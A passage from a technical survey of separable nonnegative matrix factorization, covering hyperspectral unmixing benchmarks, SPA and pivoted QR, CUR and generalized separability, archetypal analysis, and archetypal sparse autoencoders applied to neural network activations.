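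These scores depend on details of the setup. For Urban, Mizutani first removed 2,995 pixels. Without this step, the linear program on reduced data scored 12.10. Another preconditioned version of SPA is missing from the table because the same code scored 12.99 on Urban in one version of MATLAB and 17.00 in another.

The references are also less independent than those for Cuprite. For each material in a scene, Mizutani used the image pixel closest to the published spectrum as the reference. A method that returns pixels can therefore achieve a perfect score, while a minimum-volume method usually cannot. The test measures how well a method finds these pixels, which are only assumed to be pure.

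Nearly pure pixels, as judged by these references, are common for some materials and rare for others. In Jasper Ridge, 27.2% of the pixels are within a score of 7 of the water reference, but only 2.3% are that close to the road reference. In Urban, very few pixels resemble either kind of roof.

This affects how well data reduction works. The reduction leaves only 20 pixels of Samson and 53 of Jasper Ridge before Mizutani adds random ones back. On Samson, 50 random pixels gave a better score (1.82) than the 20 extreme pixels plus 30 random ones (3.72), because the scene has so many nearly pure pixels that a random sample includes several of each material. Urban needs the extreme pixels because some of its materials, such as roofs, are rare. There, 10,000 random pixels scored worse (14.52) than a sample that included the 483 extreme pixels (7.98).

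Maps of the estimated weights show which materials an algorithm has confused. On Urban with r = 6, Nadisic and colleagues found that SPA and vertex component analysis both mixed grass with asphalt and dirt, and that SPA blurred the metal roofs. Replacing single pixels with averages or medians of nearly pure ones separated both the grass and the roofs well. In Gillis's test on the same scene with r = 8, XRAY took about half a minute and had a reconstruction error of 6.82%, between those of SNPA and SPA, but did not separate grass from trees.

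### Why pure pixels can be missing

Coarse resolution is the simplest reason for a lack of pure pixels. If each pixel covers a square 20 meters wide, a straight road 6 meters wide fills less than 40% of any pixel, whatever its angle. Flying lower or using a higher-resolution camera could solve this.

Higher resolution does not help when the materials mix as fine grains. *Spectral Unmixing Comparison with Sparse, Iterative and Mixed Integer Programming Models* (2025) describes Cuprite as a prime site for studying such intimate mixtures, and *A Fast Hyperplane-Based Minimum-Volume Enclosing Simplex Algorithm for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2015) gives images of the retina as another example. If even one material has no pure pixel, |det(H_S)| is below 1 for every choice of r pixels, so the largest simplex N-FINDR can find is too small.

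Intimate mixing also breaks the linear model, because light scatters from one grain to another before it reaches the camera. In Hapke's model, the albedos of the grains average linearly, but the measured reflectance is a nonlinear function of albedo. Mixtures of two materials then lie on a curve instead of a straight line. If the curve bends outward, a mixture can become a corner of the data cloud and look like an additional material. Layered scenes can cause a similar problem, because light may bounce from a leaf to the soil and back up, which adds products of the leaf and soil reflectances to the spectrum.

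Even a pixel that contains only one material may represent that material poorly. The spectrum of grass, for instance, varies across a field, so its pure pixels form a small cloud instead of a single point. Nadisic and colleagues note that SPA and vertex component analysis select a pixel at the edge of this cloud, where the spectra are atypical of the material. One remedy, called endmember bundles in *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2023), is to represent each material by several spectra.

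Changes in illumination mostly multiply a spectrum by a constant. Shadow does not cause SPA to select the wrong pixels, but a mixed pixel on a sun-facing slope can be brighter than every pure pixel, and SPA may select it unless the analyst normalizes the data first.

### Checks and alternatives

To check whether the selected pixels are pure, practitioners match the extracted spectra against a library and compare the resulting maps with existing knowledge of the site. They also consider where the pixels lie in the image. Many methods assume that the neighbors of a pure pixel are also pure, or nearly so, which makes an isolated extreme pixel suspicious.

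Practitioners who doubt that every material has a pure pixel often use minimum-volume methods. These fit the smallest simplex that contains the data and can recover corners where no pixel lies, provided that enough mixtures lie on each face. They do not always do better than methods that assume pure pixels. At Cuprite, minimum-volume simplex analysis had larger angles than vertex component analysis for both kinds of kaolinite and for alunite. *Dual Simplex Volume Maximization for Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Abdolali, Barbarino and Gillis, 2024) compared another minimum-volume method with SNPA, using the mean-removed spectral angle to published spectra. The scores were nearly equal on Samson, at 2.58 for the minimum-volume method and 2.78 for SNPA, but on Jasper Ridge they were 6.03 and 22.27.

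SNPA's poor score on Jasper Ridge is more likely to come from selecting the wrong pixels than from a lack of suitable ones, because the convex model of Pan and colleagues, which combines groups of actual pixels, came within 6.23% of the reference spectra there.

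## Column subset selection and CUR decomposition

SPA returns r columns from any matrix of rank at least r, even if none of them is pure. Such columns can still serve as a sample that stands in for the rest of the data. Choosing them for this purpose is called column subset selection. If X_S denotes the m-by-r matrix of chosen columns, the task is to make the minimum of

‖X − X_S Y‖_F

over all real r-by-n matrices Y as small as possible, where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Separable factorization adds the demand that Y be nonnegative. This can change how many columns are needed. Three of the four images in Pan and Doshi-Velez's counterexample reproduce the fourth exactly if one weight may be −1, so column subset selection needs three columns and separable factorization needs all four.

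A CUR decomposition uses actual rows as well. It approximates X by a product CUR, where C consists of columns of X, R consists of rows of X, and U is a small matrix that links them. For a given C and R, the best choice is U = C⁺XR⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. Pan and Gillis (2019), in *Generalized Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, point out that if X has rank r, any r linearly independent columns and any r linearly independent rows give an exact decomposition. To see why, let G be the r-by-r block where the chosen rows and columns cross. The columns of C span all columns of X, so X = CA for some matrix A. Restricting this equation to the chosen rows gives R = GA. Since R has rank r, G is invertible, so A = G⁻¹R and X = CG⁻¹R. This argument doesn't assume that the chosen columns or rows are pure, so an exact CUR decomposition is not evidence that they are.

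### Pivoted QR and volume

QR factorization with column pivoting selects the same columns as SPA because both take the longest residual in each round, provided they break ties the same way. QR also scales each selected residual to unit length, stores it as a column of a matrix Q and records its original length on the diagonal of a triangular matrix T. The product QT equals the reordered columns of X. In the first SPA example, the selected columns (3, 0, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0) give a T with rows (3, 1, 1), (0, 2.24, 0.89) and (0, 0, 1.79). Its diagonal entries are the norms in bold in that example's table.

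Their product is the volume that the selected columns span, because adding a column x to a set S multiplies the volume by the distance from x to the span of S, as in base times height:

vol(S ∪ {x}) = vol(S) · ‖(I − P_S)x‖,

where P_S projects onto that span. By taking the longest residual, SPA therefore enlarges the volume as much as any single column can.

Greedy selection may not find the r columns with the largest volume, and finding them is NP-hard. Pivoted QR is known to reach at least 1/r! of the largest volume. *Revisiting column subset selection through the lens of submodularity* adds a bound on the logarithm of the volume. A column's residual can only shrink as the selection grows, so a column adds less to the log-volume the later it joins. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and by a general theorem on greedy maximization, the greedy log-volume falls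 short of the best value by at most a fraction (1 − 1/r)^r of that value, which is less than 37%. This bound requires the columns of X to be linearly independent and all its singular values to be at least 1.

If r = 5 and the largest volume is one million, the factorial bound guarantees a volume of about 8,300 and the logarithmic bound about 10,800. The logarithmic bound requires linearly independent columns, so it does not apply directly to a typical hyperspectral image, which has more pixels than wavelengths. For such matrices, the paper analyzes a slightly perturbed copy of X and obtains a weaker bound.

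A slower method by Gu and Eisenstat swaps a selected column for an unselected one whenever this increases the volume. Its corresponding bound is 50%. The paper offers this difference as an explanation for how well plain pivoting works in practice, but both figures are worst-case limits. Swaps that start from SPA's selection cannot reduce the volume.

### A good subset without the true basis

Suppose the data columns are the six orderings of (2, 1, 0). Up to scaling, the only exact nonnegative factorization with r = 3 uses the three unit vectors. No data column is pure, because each has two thirds of its weight on one unit vector and one third on another. The six columns are the vertices of a hexagon, so all of them are extreme rays and the data are not separable with r = 3.

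All six columns have norm √5, so SPA may start with (2, 1, 0). It then selects (0, 1, 2). The remaining four columns tie, so SPA may select (2, 0, 1) next. These three columns span a volume of 6, while (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) span a volume of 9.

As a column subset, SPA's selection is perfect, because three independent columns reproduce everything in three dimensions. For example,

(1, 2, 0) = 1.5 × (2, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 2) − (2, 0, 1).

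With nonnegative weights, however, the best fit to (1, 2, 0) has an error of 1.22, more than half the vector's length. None of the selected columns consists mainly of the second unit vector. Scaling the unit vectors to the data's column sum of 3 turns the second into (0, 3, 0), which is 2.83 away from the nearest selected column.

The columns SPA selects are still widely spread on such data, and *Subset selection for matrices by column exchange* (2026) describes the output of pivoted QR as a well-conditioned basis. The smallest singular value of the selected columns is at least σ_r(X)/(2^r√(n − r)). For r = 5 and an image of 47,750 pixels, this worst-case bound is loose, since it allows that singular value to be about 7,000 times smaller than σ_r(X).

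A user can compute the reconstruction error without knowing W. After r rounds of SPA, the length of the longest residual column equals the largest error left when each data column is approximated by its best real linear combination of the selected columns. This holds for any data. Recovering W needs a different guarantee. SPA's noise guarantee bounds the distance between the selected columns and the true basis vectors, but it requires separability and low noise, and a user cannot confirm either from small residuals.

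Recovery implies reconstruction. If every selected column is within δ of its basis vector and the weights sum to at most one, the true weights reproduce each data column to within δ + ε. The converse fails for the hexagon, where the reconstruction error is zero but not all the basis vectors are recovered.

### Some basis vectors from columns, others from rows

In a collection of documents, a topic may have no document to itself but still have an anchor word. Pan and Gillis therefore require only one or the other for each topic. They call X generalized separable if

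X = X(:, K₁)P₁ + P₂X(K₂, :),

where K₁ lists r₁ columns, K₂ lists r₂ rows, and P₁ and P₂ are nonnegative. The selected columns are the basis vectors of the first r₁ topics. The selected rows give the weights of the other r₂ topics in every document, and the columns of P₂ are the basis vectors of those topics. Each selected column and row must represent only itself, which forces X to be zero wherever a selected row crosses a selected column. In other words, a document about a single topic cannot contain the anchor word of another.

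Selecting both columns and rows can make a factorization much smaller. Pan and Gillis construct matrices of any size for which three columns and three rows are enough, although selecting only columns would require every column and selecting only rows would require every row.

The drawback is that the decomposition need not be unique. For the matrix with rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 1), we can select columns 1 and 2 with row 3, or column 1 with rows 2 and 3. Even with the first selection, the third basis vector is not unique. The two 2s in the last column can come from the selected columns, the selected row or both, so the vector can be any (a, b, 1) with a and b between 0 and 2.

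Pan and Gillis's main algorithm extends the self-dictionary program of Gillis and Luce. It looks for nonnegative matrices Y and Z such that X ≈ XY + ZX and the sum of their diagonal entries is small. Large diagonal entries of Y mark the columns to select, and those of Z mark the rows. Because the method has n² + m² unknowns, it is practical only for up to about a thousand rows and columns. Pan and Gillis could not prove that it finds the right rows and columns, even when there is little noise.

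They also propose a fast heuristic based on SPA. It rescales X so that all columns have the same sum and all rows have the same sum. In each round it compares n times the squared length of the longest column with m times that of the longest row, selects the column or row with the larger value, and projects it out. The heuristic can fail on exact data. In a 5-by-5 example that needs two columns and two rows, it picks three of one kind and one of the other.

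One experiment used 100-by-100 matrices that each needed 20 columns and 20 rows, with 25 matrices per noise level. The convex method found all 40 as long as the total norm of the noise was at most 48% of that of the exact data. The heuristic missed a few even at low noise. Plain SPA can select only columns or only rows, so it never found more than half. Selecting both was less necessary for real text, where the convex method selected only rows or only columns in 5 of 15 document collections.

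### A core of rows and columns

Pan and Ng (2021), in *Co-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, require more structure than separability. They write X = P₁SP₂, where P₁ and P₂ are nonnegative and the core S is the submatrix of X formed by selected rows and columns. P₁ must contain an identity matrix in the selected rows, and P₂ must contain one in the selected columns. They prove that such a core exists exactly when X and Xᵀ are both separable. The number of selected rows may differ from the number of selected columns.

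Their motivation is that a document about a single topic should contain an anchor word for that topic, but the definition does not require this. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is its own core, and neither row is an anchor word for either column. The matrix equals both itself times the identity and the identity times itself, so two different sets of basis vectors fit it exactly. Pan and Ng do prove that, among factorizations whose core comes from the data, P₁, S and P₂ are unique up to order and scaling if the rank of X equals both the number of selected rows and the number of selected columns.

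When X is sparse, selecting rows and columns independently can leave a core with empty rows or columns. Pan and Ng's algorithm therefore alternates, selecting rows using only the current columns, then columns using only those rows, until the selection stops changing. On a news collection with 30 labeled topics, it chose 30 words and 30 documents, but they covered only 18 of the topics. Those 18 were mostly the larger topics and accounted for 89% of the documents.

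### Two-sided separability

The ambiguity disappears if the core is diagonal. Take the matrix

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Columns 1 and 2 are pure, and so are rows 1 and 2. Row 1 crosses column 1 at the entry 1, and row 2 crosses column 2 at the entry 2. The other two crossings are zero. Multiplying each pure column by its matching pure row and dividing by the entry they share gives

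(1, 0, 1)ᵀ(1, 0, 2)/1 + (0, 2, 1)ᵀ(0, 2, 2)/2.

The first term has the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2), and the second has (0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Their sum is X.

In their 2026 uniqueness result, Wang and Yuan give an exact condition on the entries of X for this case. Suppose X is a sum of r nonnegative rank-one terms, each a basis vector times its row of weights. The condition is that there are r distinct rows i₁, …, i_r and r distinct columns j₁, …, j_r with

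X(i_k, j_k) > 0 for every k, and X(i_k, j_l) = 0 whenever k ≠ l.

This is equivalent to two-sided separability, meaning that H has a pure column and W a marker row for every basis vector. No shorter nonnegative factorization then exists, every one with r terms has the same terms, and

X = Σ_k X(:, j_k) X(i_k, :) / X(i_k, j_k).

The proof for matrices can be short because nonnegative terms cannot cancel. Some term must be positive at each entry (i_k, j_k). No term can be positive at two of these entries, because it would then also be positive at (i_k, j_l), where X is zero. The r entries therefore require r different terms. If there are exactly r terms, each must be zero on the selected rows and columns of all the others. Column j_k is then a multiple of the kth basis vector and row i_k is a multiple of its weights. Dividing their outer product by the shared entry removes the scale factors.

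The pattern of zeros alone does not guarantee that a factorization into r terms exists. If the last entry in the example were 4 instead of 3, the pattern would stay the same, but the matrix would have rank 3, so two terms could not reproduce it. In practice, one can check whether the formula reproduces X. If it does, the factorization exists and is unique.

The formula is also a CUR decomposition in which U is diagonal with positive entries. Pan and Ng show that an exact CUR decomposition with a nonnegative U always yields a core. When the selected block G is invertible, U must equal G⁻¹, and a nonnegative matrix has a nonnegative inverse only if it is diagonal up to reordering. A nonnegative matrix of rank r therefore has an exact CUR decomposition with r columns, r rows and a nonnegative U if and only if it is two-sided separable.

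Two-sided separability is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, since the hexagon data have no pure column but still have a unique nonnegative factorization with r = 3. The condition also depends on exact zeros, so it suits word counts better than spectra. If every material in an aerial image reflects some light at every wavelength, W has no marker rows, so the image cannot satisfy the condition even if it contains a pure pixel of each material.

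## Archetypal analysis and dictionaries built from data points

Most of the methods so far copy the columns of W from the data. Archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994, also accepts weighted averages of data columns. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a project on ozone in the lower atmosphere. Simulating one day often took a full day of computing, so the researchers could model only a few days and wanted to pick "prototypical" ones.

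The method approximates each data column by a weighted average of r archetypes, and each archetype must itself be a weighted average of data columns. With the archetypes as the columns of W = XB, it minimizes

‖X − XBH‖_F²

over all n-by-r matrices B and r-by-n matrices H whose entries are nonnegative and whose columns sum to one. The product BH has the same role as the matrix C in self-dictionary methods, but an archetype may draw on any number of data columns. A variant called archetypoid analysis allows only a single 1 in each column of B, so its archetypes are actual data columns.

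The position of the origin has no effect here, unlike in SPA, because both sets of weights sum to one.

### The alternating algorithm

Chen, Mairal and Harchaoui (2014), in *Fast and Robust Archetypal Analysis for Representation Learning*, give the standard algorithm in this form:

1. Start with r randomly chosen data columns as archetypes.
2. Keep W fixed and find, for each data column, the closest weighted average of the archetypes. This gives H.
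3. Keep H fixed and update the archetypes one at a time. For archetype w_k, let h be the kth row of H, written as a column, and let R = X − WH. Without constraints, the best new position would be w_k + Rh/‖h‖². Replace w_k with the weighted average of data columns closest to this point, and update R.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Like the usual heuristics for nonnegative factorization, the algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, because each update is a convex problem but the joint problem in B and H is not. For example, suppose the data are the numbers 0 and 1, and r = 2. The archetypes can be 0 and 1 in either order, and both solutions have zero error. Averaging the two solutions sets every entry of B and H to ½, which puts both archetypes at ½ and gives an error of ½. A convex function is never higher midway between two minima than at the minima.

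The result can therefore depend on the starting point. Alcacer and colleagues advise running the algorithm several times and comparing the archetypes as well as the errors, because runs with similar errors can return different archetypes.

### With and without pure columns

For r = 1, the best archetype is the mean of the data. *A Note on Archetypal Analysis and the Approximation of Convex Hulls* (Bauckhage, 2014) restates Cutler and Breiman's result that when r equals the number of corners of the data's convex hull, those corners are the only archetypes that give zero error. For exactly separable data whose weights sum to one, archetypal analysis and separable factorization therefore have the same solution, even if W lacks full rank. The alternating algorithm for archetypal analysis may not reach this solution, but SPA is certain to find it if W has full rank.

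If r is smaller than q, some best set of archetypes still lies on the boundary of the hull, but those archetypes need not be data points. For example, if the data are the four corners of a unit square and r = 3, using three corners as archetypes gives a squared error of 0.5, while using two neighboring corners and the midpoint of the opposite side reduces it to 0.4.

If r is too small, the archetypes can be mixtures even when the data contain many pure columns. With six orthonormal data columns and r = 3, selecting three columns leaves a squared error of 4. Averaging the six columns in pairs leaves an error of 3, the minimum for any rank-3 approximation, so the best archetypes are equal mixtures of two unrelated columns. For q orthonormal columns, Bauckhage's formulas give an error of (q − r)(r + 1)/r for selection and q − r for averaging. Averaging always has the smaller error, although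 the difference is small for large r.

When no column is pure, archetypes cannot recover the true basis. In the earlier hexagon example, where the data points are the six orderings of (2, 1, 0), every archetype is at least 1.22 from each of the true basis vectors (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Raising r to 6 reduces the error to zero, but the archetypes are then the six data points, which are all mixtures.

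### Letting archetypes leave the hull

Javadi and Montanari (2017), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis*, turn the constraint into a penalty. Let D(A; B) be the sum of squared distances from the columns of A to the convex hull of the columns of B. They minimize

D(X; W) + λD(W; X).

The first term measures how badly the archetypes fit the data, and the second measures how far they lie from the data's convex hull. As λ goes to infinity, the archetypes are forced into the hull, and the method becomes Cutler and Breiman's. When λ is very small, the method chooses the archetypes closest to the hull from among those that fit the data almost perfectly.

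The closest set can differ from the true one. Javadi and Montanari examine hexagons made by cutting the corners off an equilateral triangle. If the cuts are small, as in the hexagon whose vertices are the six orderings of (3, 1, 0), the closest enclosing triangle has the true corners (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4). With larger cuts, as for the orderings of (3, 2, 0), the closest triangle has corners (3, 3, −1), (3, −1, 3) and (−1, 3, 3), none of which resembles a true basis vector. The orderings of (2, 1, 0) are the borderline case, where two triangles are equally close. Requiring W to be nonnegative would exclude the wrong triangle in these examples.

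Their noise guarantee uses a number α between 0 and 1 that measures how clearly the true archetypes beat the alternatives. Let X₀ be the noiseless data, and write d for the square root of D. Then α is the largest number such that every W′ whose hull contains X₀ satisfies

d(W′; X₀) ≥ d(W; X₀) + α(d(W′; W) + d(W; W′)).

A tie between two solutions gives α = 0, and separable data give α = 1. The theorem covers a version that minimizes D(W; X) while keeping every data column within ε of the hull of the archetypes. If the hull of X₀ contains an (r − 1)-dimensional ball of radius μ, and

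ε ≤ αμ/(30r^{3/2}),

then the square root of the summed squared errors is at most Cr^{5/2}ε/α, where C = 120(σ₁(W)/μ) · max(1, κ(W)/√r), σ₁(W) is the largest singular value and κ(W) is the condition number.

For three orthonormal basis vectors with pure columns, this allows noise of up to 0.26%, close to the 0.31% for SPA, but the error bound is about 4,600ε, compared with 81ε for SPA. At the highest permitted noise, the bound equals 12, which is useless for vectors of length 1. The theorem is valuable because it also applies to data without pure columns. It assumes that r is known and that an algorithm finds the global minimum, but the algorithms Javadi and Montanari propose are guaranteed to reach only a stationary point.

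In their main experiment, Javadi and Montanari mixed the infrared spectra of caffeine, sucrose, lactose and trioctanoin in random proportions. None of the 250 mixtures was pure, and only 9 contained just two substances. An ordinary nonnegative factorization fitted the mixtures almost perfectly but returned inaccurate spectra, and so did a method that assumes separability. The penalized method recovered all four spectra well, including from slightly noisy data. For the noisy data, they chose λ to roughly minimize the error, which requires knowing the true spectra.

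### Interpreting an archetype

Chen and colleagues point out that an archetype usually combines only a few data points, in proportions given by the entries of B. An analyst can look for what those points have in common, as geneticists do with the members of a cluster. Bauckhage adds that archetypes inherit the nature of the data, so nonnegative data have nonnegative archetypes. A factor without constraints on its location might not correspond to anything that occurs.

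For these reasons, an archetype is likely to resemble something real, but it may not be a pure ingredient. Alcacer and colleagues describe archetypes as idealized pure forms, but warn that the method may fail to identify the pure forms even when they lie in the hull. In one of their examples, ten points follow a line and an eleventh lies off it, and a fit with r = 3 clearly separates the eleventh point from the rest. This helps in a search for anomalies, but it can also turn a faulty measurement into a "pure type". Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by penalizing large errors linearly instead of quadratically, so the fit gains less from using an archetype to represent one outlier.

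Curvature can also turn mixtures into corners, as with intimately mixed minerals. On a sphere, every data point is a corner. Van Dijk, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Archetypal Spaces Using Neural Networks*, spread 2,000 points over a triangle and projected them onto smaller and smaller spheres. Linear archetypal analysis found the triangle's corners while the surface was nearly flat but failed as it became more curved. Their neural network, which learns to flatten the data, still found them. Alcacer and colleagues caution that a flexible enough network can map almost any observations to the corners, so the archetypes may depend on the learned map as much as on the data.

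### Archetypal sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study neural networks face a similar factorization problem. A network layer produces an activation vector, a list of numbers, for each input position, such as an image patch or a word fragment. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reconstruct these vectors as sparse nonnegative combinations of learned directions, called features. If the activation vectors are the columns of X, the directions are the columns of the dictionary W, and the SAE's encoder computes H. In a TopK SAE, the encoder keeps only the k largest weights for each position.

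Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn very different dictionaries if their random seeds differ. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured this as the average cosine similarity between the directions of two dictionaries under the best one-to-one matching. TopK SAEs trained on activations from DINOv2, a vision model, scored only about 0.54.

Their remedy is to build the dictionary from data points. With more than 100 million activation vectors, B would be far too large to train, so they first reduce the data to 32,000 averages by k-means clustering. If Z holds these centroids, the dictionary is

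W = ZB + Λ,

where the columns of B are nonnegative and sum to one, and each column of Λ has length at most δ. Setting δ = 0 gives the archetypal SAE. A small positive δ gives the relaxed version, in which a direction can move slightly out of the centroids' hull.

This keeps only part of archetypal analysis. The encoder's weights need not sum to one, and centroids are typical points instead of extreme ones. Alcacer and colleagues note that the constraint limits where the directions can lie but doesn't push them outward, so they can no longer be interpreted as extremes. Fel and colleagues also tried candidates from outlier detection and from convex hulls in reduced dimensions, but k-means worked best.

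Centering the activations first weakens the constraint further. The centroids then average to zero when weighted by cluster size, so the origin lies inside their hull, and the hull extends in every direction the centroids span. The constraint limits the length of a dictionary vector but not its direction, and the encoder can make up for a short vector with a larger weight.

Convex NMF also builds its factors from weighted averages of data points. The table gives results for dictionaries of 2,000 directions on DINOv2. Its last column is the average, over the dictionary, of one minus the cosine similarity between each direction and its nearest activation vector.

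| Method | Stability | Variance explained | Distance to nearest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% | 0.551 |
| SAE with a penalty on the sum of weights | 0.710 | 83.9% | 0.451 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% | 0.060 |

The relaxed version was as stable as convex NMF and fitted the data almost as well as the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues tested whether SAEs could separate objects in collages of four objects each. For each object, they looked for a feature whose weight, compared with a threshold, showed whether the object was present. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for the TopK SAE. The collections contained 9 to 20 objects, so if all were equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. High accuracy also doesn't require pure directions, since a mixed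 direction's weight can still track one object.

### The effect of a shared starting point

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes the stability gain to initialization. In Fel and colleagues' code, B starts as an identity matrix and the k-means centroids are the same in every run, so two archetypal SAEs start with identical dictionaries, while two TopK SAEs start with different random ones. The high agreement between archetypal SAEs after training could therefore be left over from their identical initialization.

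To test this, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and tracked the distance between the two dictionaries, defined as one minus the cosine similarity between each direction and its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary, averaged over all directions. When both archetypal runs started from the centroids, the distance stayed near zero. When each archetypal run started from its own random B, the distance began at about 0.88 and was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Two ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts ended at about 0.17. In this test, the archetypal constraint made independent runs converge more slowly toward the same dictionary.

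A second experiment gave ordinary SAEs the same advantage. The table shows the final distance after one-to-one matching, followed by the fraction of variance explained. The DINOv2 data are images of rabbits from Fel and colleagues' demonstration notebook.

| SAE | Starting dictionaries | DINOv2 | Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Different, random | 0.433 / 0.573 | 0.200 / 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Same centroids | 0.243 / 0.542 | 0.170 / 0.758 |
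| Ordinary | Same centroids | 0.068 / 0.570 | 0.112 / 0.914 |

An ordinary SAE started from the centroids gave more stable dictionaries and a better fit than the archetypal constraint did, so the constraint is unnecessary for a user who only wants repeatable dictionaries. This kind of repeatability is not evidence that the features are real, and agreement between runs with different starts is more informative. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 share a large set of features across seeds, and that this set collapses when GPT-2's weights are random.

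Brzozowski and Chung also question the similarity measure, because a large common mean in the activations makes all centroids point roughly the same way. Before centering, the average cosine similarity between two centroids was 0.30 for DINOv2 and 0.36 for Pythia-160m, and after centering it was about zero. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the data, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Even if the mean was not removed, a bias of 0.3 could not by itself produce a stability of 0.927.

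The shared start alone undermines the original comparison, but the evidence that the constraint slows agreement is limited to one layer of one small model with a single group of settings. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that longer training could change the order. They did not test random archetypal starts on DINOv2, and they make no claim about the method's other benefits, such as its results on the collages.

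### Contamination from mixed data points

A weighted average cannot be purer than the purest point in it. If the weights in H sum to one and no data column has more than 80% of its weight on a given basis vector, no average of data columns does either. The k-means step can reduce purity further by averaging a few pure examples with many mixed ones.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply this concern to narrow features that belong to a broader family, such as apple and pear within fruit. In their model, a family has K members with the directions v + βr_i, where v is shared, the r_i are orthogonal to v and to each other, and β is the size of the individual part. An activation vector is the sum of the k members present. Coding each member separately fits it exactly but uses k features, at a cost of λ each. Using only v costs λ plus an error of β²k. The shared direction is therefore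 cheaper once λ reaches

β²k/(k − 1).

For archetypal SAEs, they assume that every available average contains traces of other members, which adds an error of β²k²/K to separate coding. This multiplies the threshold for merging by 1 − k/K. With β² = 0.25, k = 2 and K = 4, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so an archetypal SAE would merge apple and pear under a weaker sparsity penalty than an ordinary SAE would.

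Zhang and colleagues label this second threshold a heuristic because it depends on the added assumption, which their model does not generally satisfy. Each member is present independently, with a probability of 0.3 in their main simulations. In a family of eight, about 20% of the samples therefore contain exactly one member. An average that puts all its weight on such a sample has no contamination. The argument holds only if these pure samples are missing or k-means blends them with others.

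Centering can also remove contamination from a direction. In the hexagon example, the average of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) is (2, ½, ½), a clear mixture. Subtracting the data mean (1, 1, 1) gives (1, −½, −½), which points in the same direction as the centered basis vector (2, −1, −1). On activations from Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues saw an archetypal SAE collapse, with the same feature strongest for every member of a family. This fits their heuristic, but poor training could also cause such a collapse.

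## What separability would require of neural activations

In a neural network, the columns of X would be activation vectors, the columns of W feature directions and the entries of H feature strengths. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give the example of a language model that must predict the word "burglary" after text about a muddy footprint and a broken window. Its activation vector might be a weighted sum of a "muddy footprint" direction, a "broken window" direction and others. They require nonnegative weights because the opposite of a feature direction would often stand for a different or contradictory concept. A pure column would come from a position where only the "muddy footprint" feature is present.

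*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term superposition for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions must then overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up others that are active at the same position.

### Pure examples

Let p_i be the probability that feature i is active at a random position. The sum of these probabilities is L0, the average number of active features. If features fire independently, the probability that only feature i is active is

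p_i · ∏_{j≠i} (1 − p_j) ≈ p_i · e^(−L0),

because 1 − p is close to e^(−p) for small p. The table shows how many positions contain one pure example on average when p_i = 0.001.

| L0 | Positions per pure example |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 150,000 |
| 10 | 22 million |
| 20 | 490 billion |
| 50 | 5·10²⁴ |

Separability requires a pure example of every feature. With 10,000 such features, L0 is 10, and it takes about 300 million positions to find at least one pure example of each with 99% probability. This is a realistic amount of data, since Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained on 512 million tokens in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. At L0 = 20, it would take over 20,000 times as many positions. Rare features need more data, in proportion to 1/p_i.

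Real features are correlated, which can make pure examples much more common. Suppose L0 is about 50 overall, but 1% of positions have only five active features on average, and every feature is a tenth as common there. Nearly all the pure examples then come from these positions. About one position in 150 million is pure for a given feature, because 0.01 × 0.0001 × e^(−5) is about 7·10⁻⁹.

Correlation between features can also rule out pure examples. If "apple" never fires without "fruit", no column will contain "apple" alone, however much data is collected. A separable method would at best return the column with the largest share of "apple", which still contains some "fruit". Similarly, a feature that is active in every column would be mixed into the best available example of every other feature.

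Nearly pure examples can be enough, because a method that tolerates noise can treat weak contributions from other features as part of N. If only a fraction q of the active features are strong enough to matter, and strengths are also independent, the exponent becomes −qL0. With L0 = 50 and q = 0.2, nearly pure examples are as common as exactly pure ones at L0 = 10. But about 40 weak features remain. If their directions are nearly orthogonal and each contribution has length t, their sum has length of about √40·t, or 6.3t. Keeping this below 10% of the main feature's length requires t to be below 1.6% of that length. The theorem for SPA is far stricter, allowing noise of only 0.31% even for five orthonormal features.

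### More features than dimensions

SPA can extract at most as many features as the activations have dimensions, and translated SPA can extract one more. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 directions on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160m. If the model had that many features, SPA would miss at least 3,328 of them.

Methods that search for corners or extreme rays do not have this limit, because a polygon in a plane can have any number of corners. They require that no feature lie in the hull of the others. For convex hulls, this holds whenever all feature directions have the same length, since no point on a sphere lies in the convex hull of other points on it.

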